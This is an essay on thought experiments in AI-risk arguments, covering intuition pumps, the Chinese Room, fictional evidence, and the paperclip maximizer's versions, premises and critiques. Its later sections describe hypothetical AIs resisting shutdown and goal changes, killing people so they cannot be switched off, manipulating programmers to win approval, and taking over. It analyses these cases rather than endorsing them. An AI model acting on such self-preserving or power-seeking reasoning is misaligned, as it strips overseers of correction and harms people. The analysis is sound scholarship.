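# Thought Experiments and Fictional Evidence in Arguments About AI Risk

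## Intuition pumps, fictional evidence and how to tell them apart

Arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on invented cases. The best known is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence (an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field) whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Another is the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. People who use such cases defend them as intuition pumps, a term the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined for stories that help a listener see a point. Critics reply that the cases are fiction, and that their inventors wrote the conclusion into the story. Both descriptions can fit the same case, so judging one requires knowing what its inventor wants to establish with it and what supports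 that conclusion apart from the story.

### Thought experiments as arguments

A thought experiment is an invented case from which someone draws a conclusion by reasoning, without observing anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) gives an example from the Roman poet Lucretius, who argued that space is infinite by imagining someone throwing a spear at its supposed edge. If the spear flies through, there is no edge, and if it bounces back, something beyond the supposed edge stopped it, and that thing is itself in space. Lucretius missed the possibility that a three-dimensional space could be finite without having an edge, just as a circle has a finite length but no end.

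How thought experiments can teach anyone about the world is an old puzzle. The philosopher of science John Norton (2004) argues in *On Thought Experiments* that they are ordinary arguments presented in a picturesque form. On his view, any knowledge they produce was already in the premises, stated or tacit, and the thinker only transforms it by inference.

Norton's own test case is a thought experiment that leads to a false conclusion. A long rod is cut from a metal plate, so that it exactly fits the slot it leaves, and is then sent obliquely towards the slot at great speed, with the two kept parallel. According to special relativity, moving bodies shrink in the direction of their motion. Seen from the plate, the rod shrinks and slips through. Seen from the rod, the slot moves and shrinks, so the rod cannot pass. Both cannot be true, so it seems natural to conclude that the shrinkage is unreal.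 Norton writes the reasoning out in numbered steps and finds the false one. It assumes that the two views are the same except that rod and slot trade places, which is easy to miss when picturing the scene. In fact, a rod and slot that are parallel in one view are tilted against each other in the other, and the tilt lets the longer rod through the shorter slot.

He adds that a good thought experiment has a structure that secures its result, and that anyone may freely change the other details. Newton's argument for absolute space used a spinning bucket of water, and it works equally well with a leather or wooden bucket. The sign that a thought experiment is sound must also be found in the experiment itself, since the fact that Einstein thought of it doesn't prove it sound.

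Philosophers have objected that Norton does not explain where the premises come from, and that a thought experiment loses its force once someone rewrites it as an argument. Perhaps people do need to picture the case to find the premises. But the modest half of his view is enough for judging a case about AI. If a case supports its conclusion, someone should be able to write down the premises that support it.

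The support an argument needs depends on the kind of conclusion it draws. One coherent case may be enough to support a possibility claim, the claim that something can happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roy Sorensen calls thought experiments of this type "necessity refuters" and they overturn a statement by showing that something it rules out is possible. Cooper, in *Thought Experiments* (2005), describes the procedure as building a model in the mind and concluding that the scenario is possible if the model is consistent. A forecast is the claim that something is likely, so it needs evidence about probabilities, which consistency can't provide. Even a possibility claim is harder to support than it looks, as Lucretius found, because a case can seem complete to everyone who considers it and still omit something.

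### Dennett's intuition pumps and the Chinese Room

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" while attacking an argument in Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. He asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook. Following the rules, he matches symbols purely by their shapes and hands other symbols back. To the people outside, the symbols they send in are a story and some questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either, and he concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

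In *The Milk of Human Intentionality*, Dennett (1980) replied that Searle had built an intuition pump, "a persuader or pedagogical tool" and typically not an engine of discovery. Dennett wrote that he liked such devices and used them himself, but that Searle had relied on misleading presentation to get his intuitions. In an interview that Brockman (1996) published as *Intuition Pumps*, Dennett said of the pumps, "They're not arguments, they're stories," and conceded that his first use of the term was derogatory.

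By 2013, when he published a book on intuition pumps, Dennett had warmed to them. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay comparing his earlier and later statements, quotes him protesting "I love intuition pumps!" and rating some excellent, some dubious and only a few deceptive. In 2013 he defined an intuition pump as a little story that provokes a heartfelt intuition about whatever thesis its teller is defending. He now found even failed pumps useful, since a dubious intuition can draw attention to what is wrong with the story's presuppositions. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, go further and argue that pumps contribute to real discovery, provided people keep revising their intuitions in the light of science.

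Norton calls thought experiments arguments and Dennett says that intuition pumps are not arguments, but the two views are fairly compatible. In a pump, the intuition takes the place of a premise that nobody has defended. Searle's Chinese Room is an example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he later restated it in three premises: programs are purely formal, minds have meaningful contents, and formal symbol-shuffling is not sufficient for meaning. Together they imply that programs are not sufficient for minds. The story of the room serves only to make the third premise convincing, and the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked that premise. In a later exchange, Dennett quotes Searle asking why his critic will not say which of the three premises he rejects, a question that makes sense only when the story has been restated as an argument.

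Dennett tests an intuition pump by "turning the knobs", which means changing its details one at a time to see whether the intuition survives. He credits the method to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. When they reprinted Searle's article in their anthology *The Mind's I*, Hofstadter and Dennett listed five knobs: the material of the simulation (paper, in Searle's version), how finely it copies the brain (at the level of concepts), its physical size (a room), the size and nature of the "demon" who carries out the steps (a man), and the demon's speed (slow).

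The philosopher John Haugeland proposed a variation on Searle's Chinese room. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another, so a tiny, very fast demon runs around her brain doing it for them, and she talks and behaves exactly as before. Searle sided with the woman, answering that her neurons "still have the right causal powers" and merely need some help. Hofstadter and Dennett then proposed enlarging her brain to the size of the Earth and slowing the demon to a human pace, which makes the story very similar to the Chinese room, and asked whose side Searle would take now.

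In 2013 Dennett turned the knob that controls the level at which the system is described. Searle focuses the reader on one man handling symbols. Early critics answered that the man is only a part and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. There would then be no system outside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. At that level of description, the critics' reply sounds silly. A higher-level description covers what the program has to accomplish. In one of Searle's own examples, a customer gets a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, and the program must work out that he did not eat it. To converse on any subject, the program would need a vast stock of such information and ways of using it, and Hofstadter and Dennett put its length at millions if not billions of pages. At this level, it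 is no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and the man's ignorance seems beside the point.

Searle had called all this "bits of paper". Hofstadter misquoted the phrase as "a few slips" while criticizing it, and Searle protested that the change completely misrepresented his argument. Dennett was delighted, and wrote that if such a small change can make or break a thought experiment, everyone whose intuitions are "up for pumping" ought to know.

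Dennett claimed only that the Chinese Room fails to prove that a program could never understand anything, not that any existing program did. Varying a thought experiment's details does not always bring agreement. The Churchlands replaced the lone man with many workers in parallel, each doing a tiny share of the job, as neurons do. Searle imagined a gymnasium full of them and thought it quite obvious that still nobody and nothing there understood Chinese. The test works best for exposing fragile intuitions. An intuition that survives every change may be sound, or it may be a prejudice that everyone in the discussion shares. Dennett distrusted even robust intuitions when they led to no new predictions or explanations.

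Dennett also had little patience with thought experiments that ignore how the world works. Suppose a cow gave birth to something atom-for-atom identical to a shark. Would it be a shark? Dennett thought a biologist would take the question for a laboured joke. Some philosophers reply that they are only suspending the laws of nature, as Galileo did when he imagined away friction. Dennett's rule of thumb is that a thought experiment's usefulness is "inversely proportional to the size of its departures from reality". The rule has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicists learn a good deal by asking whether stars would have formed under a different law of gravity. The rule is also hard to apply to future machines, because the two sides of the AI risk debate disagree about how far from reality those machines are.

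### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Dennett worried that a story might produce the wrong intuition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, worried about fictional evidence, meaning invented events that people generalize from as if they had been observed. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he reported that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people responded with the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

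Storytellers choose events for drama. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without a successor. That may be much more probable than a story in which heroes beat off an army of robots, but it would be no fun to watch. Yudkowsky argues that correcting for this bias would not be enough, because a novelist has to choose one particular weapon for the hero, while a forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes or say "I don't know". He parodies a story written as a forecast, in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Each specific detail makes a scene more vivid but also makes it less likely to happen as described.

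Yudkowsky suggests that people remember films as they would historical cases, even though hardly anyone believes the films are true. They object that a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it had happened. He caught himself making the same mistake. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers would not raise intelligence much, Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that the character did not exist. Vinge's decision to write the character that way might be slight evidence of what Vinge expected, but the character's misfortunes are not evidence of anything. Yudkowsky bases his argument on conversations and general findings about priming, and does not measure how far a film shifts anyone's estimates.

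The essay's arithmetic is sounder. Yudkowsky calls the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition, and complains that people who open a discussion with it lack the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth discussing. A bit here is the amount of evidence that doubles the odds on a claim, so *n* bits multiply the odds by 2^*n*. A 100-bit proposition starts at odds of about 1 to 2^100.

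| Bits of evidence so far | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2^100 | about 8 in 10^31 |
| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 105 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are 1 to 2^2, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of one in five. Seven more bits multiply the odds by 128, to 32 to 1. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to make the claim a serious candidate among an enormous number of rivals, and very little is needed to confirm it after that.

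Yudkowsky's *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* illustrates the reason with a lottery that draws six numbers from seventy, which allows 131,115,985 tickets. Suppose a box always beeps for the winning ticket and beeps for a losing one a quarter of the time. Each beep multiplies the odds that a ticket is the winner by four, which amounts to two bits of evidence. A ticket needs 14 beeps from independent boxes to reach odds of 2 to 1, and three more to reach 128 to 1. Someone who asks "Is it this ticket, yes or no?" before consulting any box has no reason to single out that ticket from the other 131 million. Asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* likewise singles out one possibility without evidence. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky infers that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence when he first wrote down the right equations. A commenter on the LessWrong copy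 of that essay objected that many theorists are equally sure of themselves and wrong, so Einstein may simply have been the lucky one. The objection is fair, but such luck can be recognized only afterwards, so it gives nobody a reason to bet on a particular guess beforehand.

The figure of 100 bits is an illustration, not a measured count. The number of bits needed depends on how much the claim specifies. "AIs will keep people in capsules" needs many, whereas "advanced AI will do great harm" covers a huge range of stories and starts from much better odds. Neither ridiculing the capsules nor describing them vividly is therefore evidence about the broader claim. Ordinary events can provide a lot of evidence. Mark Xu calculates that a stranger who hears him give his name receives roughly 24 bits, because people's names strongly influence the names they give. A film script provides very little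 evidence about the future, because the actual future has almost no influence on what a screenwriter writes.

Fiction can still suggest a hypothesis that a reader had never thought of. *Learning from counterfactuals* mentions this under Wei Dai's term, "fictional insight". Yudkowsky fears that a famous film instead reduces the number of hypotheses people consider. Those who start from *The Matrix* ask who will win a war between humans and machines, and never consider how many kinds of mind an AI might have or how much depends on the way its makers set it up. He was writing about Hollywood, but the same objection applies to a philosopher's invented machine when someone cites its behavior as evidence.

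He also names a related mistake, arguing from imaginary evidence. In his example, a man insists that anyone who reached the rainbow's end would find gold there, and takes this as proof that he is right. The man has predicted an observation and then counted it as evidence, though no one has made it. Someone would make the same mistake about AI by arguing that if anyone built such a system it would deceive its makers, and that this shows how dangerous these systems are. The predicted deception follows from the speaker's theory, so it cannot also be a reason to believe the theory. Careful thought experiments probably invite this mistake more than films do, because the author reasons out what would happen step by step and the result comes to feel like a finding.

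### Four checks

These sources yield four questions to put to any invented case.

1. Is the claim one of possibility or of likelihood? To support "an AI could start a nuclear war", one coherent story may be enough, provided that nothing in it breaks the laws of nature. "An AI will probably start one" needs evidence from outside the story. Many arguments establish the weaker claim and then carry on as if they had established the stronger.

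2. Are the premises stated? Write the case out in steps, as Norton did with the rod and the slot, until the conclusion follows without help from the picture. Then ask of each step whether anyone would accept it on its own.

3. Does the intuition survive changed details? Alter them one at a time, including the level at which the story describes the system. If the intuition disappears with a detail that has nothing to do with the thesis, distrust it. If it disappears with a detail the thesis does depend on, that detail is a premise and belongs in the written list.

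4. What has anyone observed? For a film the answer is nothing. A thought experiment adds no observations either, though its premises may rest on some, and those count for as much as they would in any other argument. When people act a scenario out there is something to observe, namely what those people did, and it takes a further argument to get from there to what a real AI would do.

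## Stating what the paperclip maximizer is meant to show

People tell the story of the paperclip maximizer in at least three ways and draw conclusions of very different strength from it, so one has to identify the claim carefully before asking whether the story supports it.

### Bostrom's two passages

The usual citation is a short conference paper. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, mentions paperclips twice, and briefly both times.

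The paperclip maximizer first appears in Bostrom's list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. One item is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom first writes that there is nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to rebel. He then writes that it also "seems perfectly possible" to have one whose sole goal is something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Both examples illustrate the same point about motives, and he doesn't say which is more likely.

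Bostrom mentions paperclips again when he discusses whether to hurry or delay the development of superintelligence. One risk is that its makers fail to give it the goal of benefiting everyone. They might build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals. Such a mistake "could result" in a machine that turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, or in a world that looks desirable but lacks something essential to human flourishing. Bostrom gives no probability for any of this. He ends by recommending that people build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could protect them from other dangers. He is unlikely to have recommended this if he thought paperclip factories were the likely result.

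### Who thought of it first

On March 11, 2003, Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians mailing list about hostile AIs with nothing but "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal seems stupid to people only because of their whole moral makeup. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that opened in late July, but he must have written it some time earlier, and he already knew Yudkowsky's work.

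Yudkowsky is not certain that he came up with the paperclip maximizer. In *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI* (2018), a podcast conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he said that as far as he knew the idea was his, but added, "It could still be Bostrom." He later offered $200 for an older message that he remembers sending, and nobody seems to have found it. An early version of the *Paperclip maximizer* wiki page on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, credited Bostrom. Editors then changed the credit to conversations between the two men, and later to Yudkowsky alone, according to the edit history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site. Either man may have had the idea first, or both may have had it independently.

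### Three versions of the story

Who came up with the idea first matters because the two men meant different things by it. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had been answering someone who thought that whatever minds smarter than ours create will be worthwhile. He worried that an AI would end up with an effectively random goal, and that the best way to fulfill it would happen to be making tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips. The builders would have intended a different goal, but would fail because it is technically difficult to get a chosen goal into an AI and keep it there. The shapes are tiny because, if each object scores one point, making the smallest object that still counts gives the most points for the material.

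Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky wrote with others, defines "paperclip" in this version as a configuration of matter that would seem worthless to us even from a very cosmopolitan perspective. Even someone who accepts that alien minds might value things humans can't yet appreciate would see no value in it.

In the best-known version of the paperclip maximizer, a person tells an AI to make paperclips. *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, an essay on LessWrong, retells this version. John asks his superintelligent AI, Mary, to get as many paperclips as she can. Mary empties his bank account, opens factories, kills everyone so that nobody can switch her off, and converts the stars to make more paperclips. *Human extinction from alignment problems* (david.a.wheeler, 2023), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, draws the usual lesson that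 computers do what people tell them and people are bad at saying exactly what they mean.

Yudkowsky dislikes this version. He told Harris that nobody at a company like Google would be foolish enough to order paperclips from such an AI, and he compared these stories to Hollywood plots that depend on somebody being stupid. The LessWrong essay objects that Mary comes across as an evil genie who might have behaved well if John had worded his wish better. John might instead ask for ten paperclips, or for a holiday in Bali, and Mary might ignore him and make huge numbers of paperclips because a quirk of her training gave her that goal.

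AI safety researchers call these two failures outer and inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, the builders give the AI a goal that differs from what they want. In inner misalignment, the AI comes out of training pursuing a goal other than the one its builders gave it. Suppose the builders want people to be happy. If they tell the AI to maximize smiles and it rearranges everyone's face, that is outer misalignment. If they specify happiness correctly but the AI learns to pursue something that merely correlated with high scores during training, that is inner misalignment. Wording the goal more carefully helps only with outer misalignment.

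| Version | What people try to give the AI | What it pursues | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | A goal that benefits people | Paperclips, after a mistake in designing its goals | Probably outer |
| Popular | As many paperclips as it can get | Paperclips without limit | Outer |
| Yudkowsky's later account | Some other goal | Something worthless, such as molecular squiggles | Inner |

Bostrom's wording is ambiguous, since a "mistake" in designing a goal system might also be a mistake about how the system learns. But nobody in his paper asks for paperclips. He did end the paragraph by warning readers to be careful what they wish for, which may have encouraged the popular version.

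It is also hard to confirm that Yudkowsky meant the squiggle version from the start. His March 2003 message describes an AI devoted to paperclips but doesn't explain how it became that way. The wiki's editors seem to have noticed this problem. They first wrote that the intended lesson was inner misalignment, and later changed this to say Yudkowsky "has since stated" that it was.

### The two theses behind the story

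All three versions rely on two claims that Bostrom (2012) made in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows for some weak constraints. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

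Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, which lets him answer the objection that a truly rational being would see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan brilliantly. A superintelligence might likewise fall short of some ideal of reason and still be very good at achieving its goals.

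In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky argued for orthogonality by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many. They would keep harvesting food and doing research, because starving or falling behind would mean fewer paperclips. Finding a good plan for making paperclips is therefore a solvable problem, and the solver doesn't have to value paperclips for their own sake. According to Yudkowsky, a system that repeatedly works out which plan leads to the most paperclips and then carries it out is already a paperclip maximizer, and it could be as effective as the civilization that was working for payment.

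Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is only the claim that at least one possible agent design pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective to have such a goal. Neither form implies that anyone would build it. An Alignment Forum version of the entry points out that the possible designs also include nice AIs. Bostrom similarly cautions in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal.

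Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A paperclip maximizer would resist being switched off, even without any fear of death, because it would expect fewer paperclips to be made. It would also resist a change of goal, since a successor that wanted something else would make fewer. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything it cared about.

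He qualifies this thesis too. An agent may have reason to change its own goals, for instance so that others will trust its promises. An agent with equally powerful rivals may not benefit from grabbing resources.

### The case in numbered steps

Writing the argument out without the story gives something like this.

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, including goals that humans would consider worthless (orthogonality).
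3. People who are trying to build a useful superintelligence could give it one of those goals by mistake.
4. For most such goals, more resources would help and being switched off would hurt, and a superintelligence would act accordingly (instrumental convergence).
5. It could become powerful enough to get its way against human opposition.
6. Humans need the matter and energy that it would use, and its goal gives it no reason to leave them any.

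**This can happen:** a superintelligence can destroy humanity in pursuit of a worthless goal, without malice and against its builders' intentions.

7. *Needed only for the default outcome.* The methods people are likely to use would usually produce a final goal that leaves no room for humans.
8. *Needed only for the default outcome.* The system would usually pursue that goal far enough to take what humans need.
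9. *Needed only for the default outcome.* Its builders would usually fail to correct the mistake in time, and nobody else would stop the system.

**This is the default outcome:** if people build a superintelligence by the methods they are likely to use, it will probably destroy humanity.

Steps 1 to 6 are claims about what can or could happen, and a coherent story may help a reader accept them. Steps 7 to 9 are claims about what would usually happen, so the last conclusion is a forecast. Someone who accepts the first six steps and gives each of the other three a probability of 90%, assuming the ones before it hold, gets about 73% for all three together. At 50% each, the result is about 13%. The paperclip example doesn't help a reader choose between those probabilities. A forecast that humanity will actually end this way needs one more premise, that people will build a superintelligence.

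The mistake in step 3 can be outer or inner, so all three versions of the story fit the list. They differ at step 7, where someone who expects bad specifications has to show that people will usually word goals badly, and someone who expects bad learning has to show that training usually goes wrong.

Bostrom's 2012 conclusions are mostly of the weaker kind. He writes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal would leave human interests alone. He goes further in one place, saying that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is somewhat relevant to step 7, but it compares two things that builders might attempt. It doesn't establish how often builders who attempt the harder one would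 end up with something like the easier one.

Other writers move from one conclusion to the other without any such step. The LessWrong wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* introduces the case as showing how an AI "could ultimately destroy humanity", and later concludes that an AI not specifically programmed to be benevolent will be almost as dangerous as a malevolent one. Geraschenko (2016) criticized this kind of move in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*. He thought that people defend orthogonality in a sense that is true but useless, then apply it in a sense that is useful but implausible, perhaps without noticing the switch.

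The early steps are easy to accept, which is one reason to state them separately from the rest. On Econlib (2016), an economist replying to a similar numbered list agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the same item's claims about means-end reasoning and moral philosophy too full of jargon to judge.

### Why paperclips

Defenders of the thought experiment chose a dull object on purpose. According to the LessWrong wiki, a paperclip maximizer is very unlikely to be built and stirs little emotion, unlike an AI meant to cure cancer or win wars. An AI that killed everyone to eliminate cancer would illustrate the same point, but listeners might argue about medicine instead.

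A dull goal also makes it harder to assume that a clever machine must share human motives. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, an early thread on the SL4 mailing list, one participant suggested that the machine might think about what paperclips are for, move on to report covers, and then give up on paper and make magnetic media. Another asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly points out that the word "psychopath" suggests a departure from human norms, which never applied to the paperclip maximizer.

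But because the goal is so dull that nobody would build such a machine, many listeners conclude that there is nothing to worry about. The popular version is open to that response because it depends on someone giving a foolish order, while Yudkowsky's version largely avoids it because nobody there wants the result. The wiki's editors renamed their entry after the squiggles, but the paperclips remain far better known.

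The paperclip maximizer can probably still illustrate orthogonality and instrumental convergence, even though its audience reads it in three ways, because an AI that wants only paperclips would behave in much the same way however it came to want them. It is a poor guide to how an AI might acquire a bad goal. A listener who has heard only about John and Mary will think the remedy is to word requests more carefully, which on Yudkowsky's account would not have helped. Anyone who uses the story to explain how an AI might acquire a bad goal should begin with what the builders were trying to make.

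## Checking the paperclip maximizer for hidden premises

The paperclip maximizer story includes several details that listeners tend to accept without discussion. The machine has a single goal, never changes it and pursues it without limit. It is brilliant, it quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else, and the best way to achieve its goal is lethal to people. Changing these details one at a time, as Dennett recommended, shows which of them the disaster depends on. Critics have challenged each one. Most of their objections weaken the forecast that disaster is the default outcome, but don't refute the claim that it is possible.

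### One goal, pursued without limit

Asking for fewer paperclips may not solve the problem, because Bostrom's machine that wanted only 32 could still go on checking its count. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay co-written by Peter Salib, retells the example with a target of exactly one million, and the checking eventually takes up the whole solar system.

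Suppose the machine cares only about the probability that exactly a million paperclips exist, and that after one count it is 99.9999% sure. A second count might reduce its doubt from one in a million to one in ten million. The gain is tiny, but the machine values nothing that the count would use up, so it counts again. If it only needed to be 99.9% sure, further counts would gain it nothing and it could stop. It might still choose a destructive way of reaching 99.9%, since its goal doesn't rule one out, but the story no longer gives a reason to expect that. The disaster depends much less on the size of the target than on the machine being a maximizer.

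Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that people will build maximizers. A true maximizer always does whatever scores highest on a fixed scale, given its beliefs. No physical system can do the necessary computation, so Grace calls every real goal-seeker a "pseudo-agent". These fall on a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, towards the other, a system that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. She thinks a robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. Customers might prefer such machines, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Goals can also be short-term. Someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering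 resources to improve their chess.

Grace provides much of the reply herself. Humans are pseudo-agents too, and they seem to her "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". Customers also have reason to want systems that work out their own strategies, because that saves them effort. Some theorists expect a system with inconsistent preferences to make itself more consistent over time. Grace answers that repairs can fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. These preferences are circular, and they remain circular if the system decides to value oranges and pears equally. She concludes that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards maximizing is, or how much maximizing a disaster requires. This uncertainty is mainly a problem for step 8 of the numbered argument, the claim that the system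 would usually pursue its goal far enough to take what humans need.

### Brilliant, but never reconsidering

The paperclip maximizer can outwit all of humanity but never decides that paperclips aren't worth making. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. Instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end, is the sense used in the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense but say the two can't be combined into a valid argument.

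Müller and Cannon also try using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If the machine has general intelligence, it should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, since humans can. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it resembles a chess program, which deals only with the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, the program would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply, and Müller and Cannon regard that ability as a mark of general intelligence. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. It seems arbitrary to them that, in the usual story, this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and conclude that it should kill everyone, but cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

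The best reply is to grant that the machine can have all of these thoughts. It can understand that people value other things above Go, and even predict how they would argue for them, without changing what it does. If it considers adopting another goal, it will judge the change by its current goal and find that it would win fewer games. Müller and Cannon consider a version of this reply, in which the machine has moral insight but no moral motivation, and say that it needs its own argument. That is true if the conclusion is a forecast of how machines will behave. Claiming only that such a machine is possible requires less, because the fact that humans sometimes revise their goals doesn't show that every intelligent mind would. Müller and Cannon also caution that they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating.

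*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore 2014) attacks a related story, in which an AI told to maximize human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet we are expected to call the machine superintelligent. Bill Hibbard had already made this objection to Yudkowsky's story of an AI that learns to recognize smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard complained that this AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human one.

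Loosemore also argues that a capable AI would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and its reasoning must often be cut short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan resulted from such an error, it would have good reason to listen. The story makes sense only if the AI replies "I don't care." Loosemore calls this hidden premise the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and blames it on a picture of AI as a logic engine with a list of goals attached.

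Defenders of these stories agree that the machine doesn't care, and say this is why it is dangerous. It understands what the programmers meant. Knowing that it makes mistakes gives it a reason to check whether its plan will work, but not to want something else. In a note added later to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand. He was concerned with how much it takes to make a superintelligence want the right things. An AI that wanted to do what its makers meant would use its understanding to do so, but its makers would have to give it that goal while it was still too simple to help them.

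I think this reply saves the story from incoherence, but it also exposes a premise about design, that the machine's goals must stay the same while its knowledge of what people mean improves. Designers could try to connect the two, for example with code that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky considered this and worried that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to get their approval. Loosemore reasonably asks why it would do that before asking them, if its instructions are to ask first. He also predicts that such a machine would probably notice the contradiction in its design and make itself safe, but this prediction relies on an invented case as much as the ones he attacks do.

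### Unrivalled power, quickly

Grace doubts that a machine would become unstoppable just by being smarter than any person. Humans are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. In her example, Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the oceans. Even with the brilliant John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. A machine somewhat smarter than one person is therefore unlikely to outdo a whole society. It may not get rich either, since its owners would probably keep what it earns.

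These points count against a takeover by a lone machine only slightly cleverer than a person. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with one another. She also accepts that systems with the combined ability of a million present-day civilizations could probably take over. The risk of takeover therefore depends largely on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals.

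The usual reason for expecting a quick takeover is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Grace points out that such loops can run at very different speeds, and that technology has long helped to improve technology. Salib argued in 2024, according to AI Frontiers, that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. If he is right, keeping one's goals can conflict with becoming more capable, and both are on Bostrom's list of useful means. But a company could still build the successor, even if the AI didn't want to.

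The possibility claim doesn't require machines to gain power quickly, since they could also accumulate it over decades. Speed matters mostly for step 9, the claim that the builders would usually fail to correct the mistake in time and that nobody else would stop the system.

### Harmful means as the best means

Grace wants "some good romance" and guesses that taking over the universe isn't the best way to get it. A takeover would help if it took no effort or resources, but it would be extremely hard and take a great deal of both. She also imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share, more or less within the law. In this scenario, everyone buys incredible amounts of stuff, but murdering all humans never looks like the best strategy. She agrees that a takeover would probably be easier for a superintelligence than for her, but asks whether it would be so much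 easier that it went from laughable to obviously best, which is a premise of the paperclip maximizer story.

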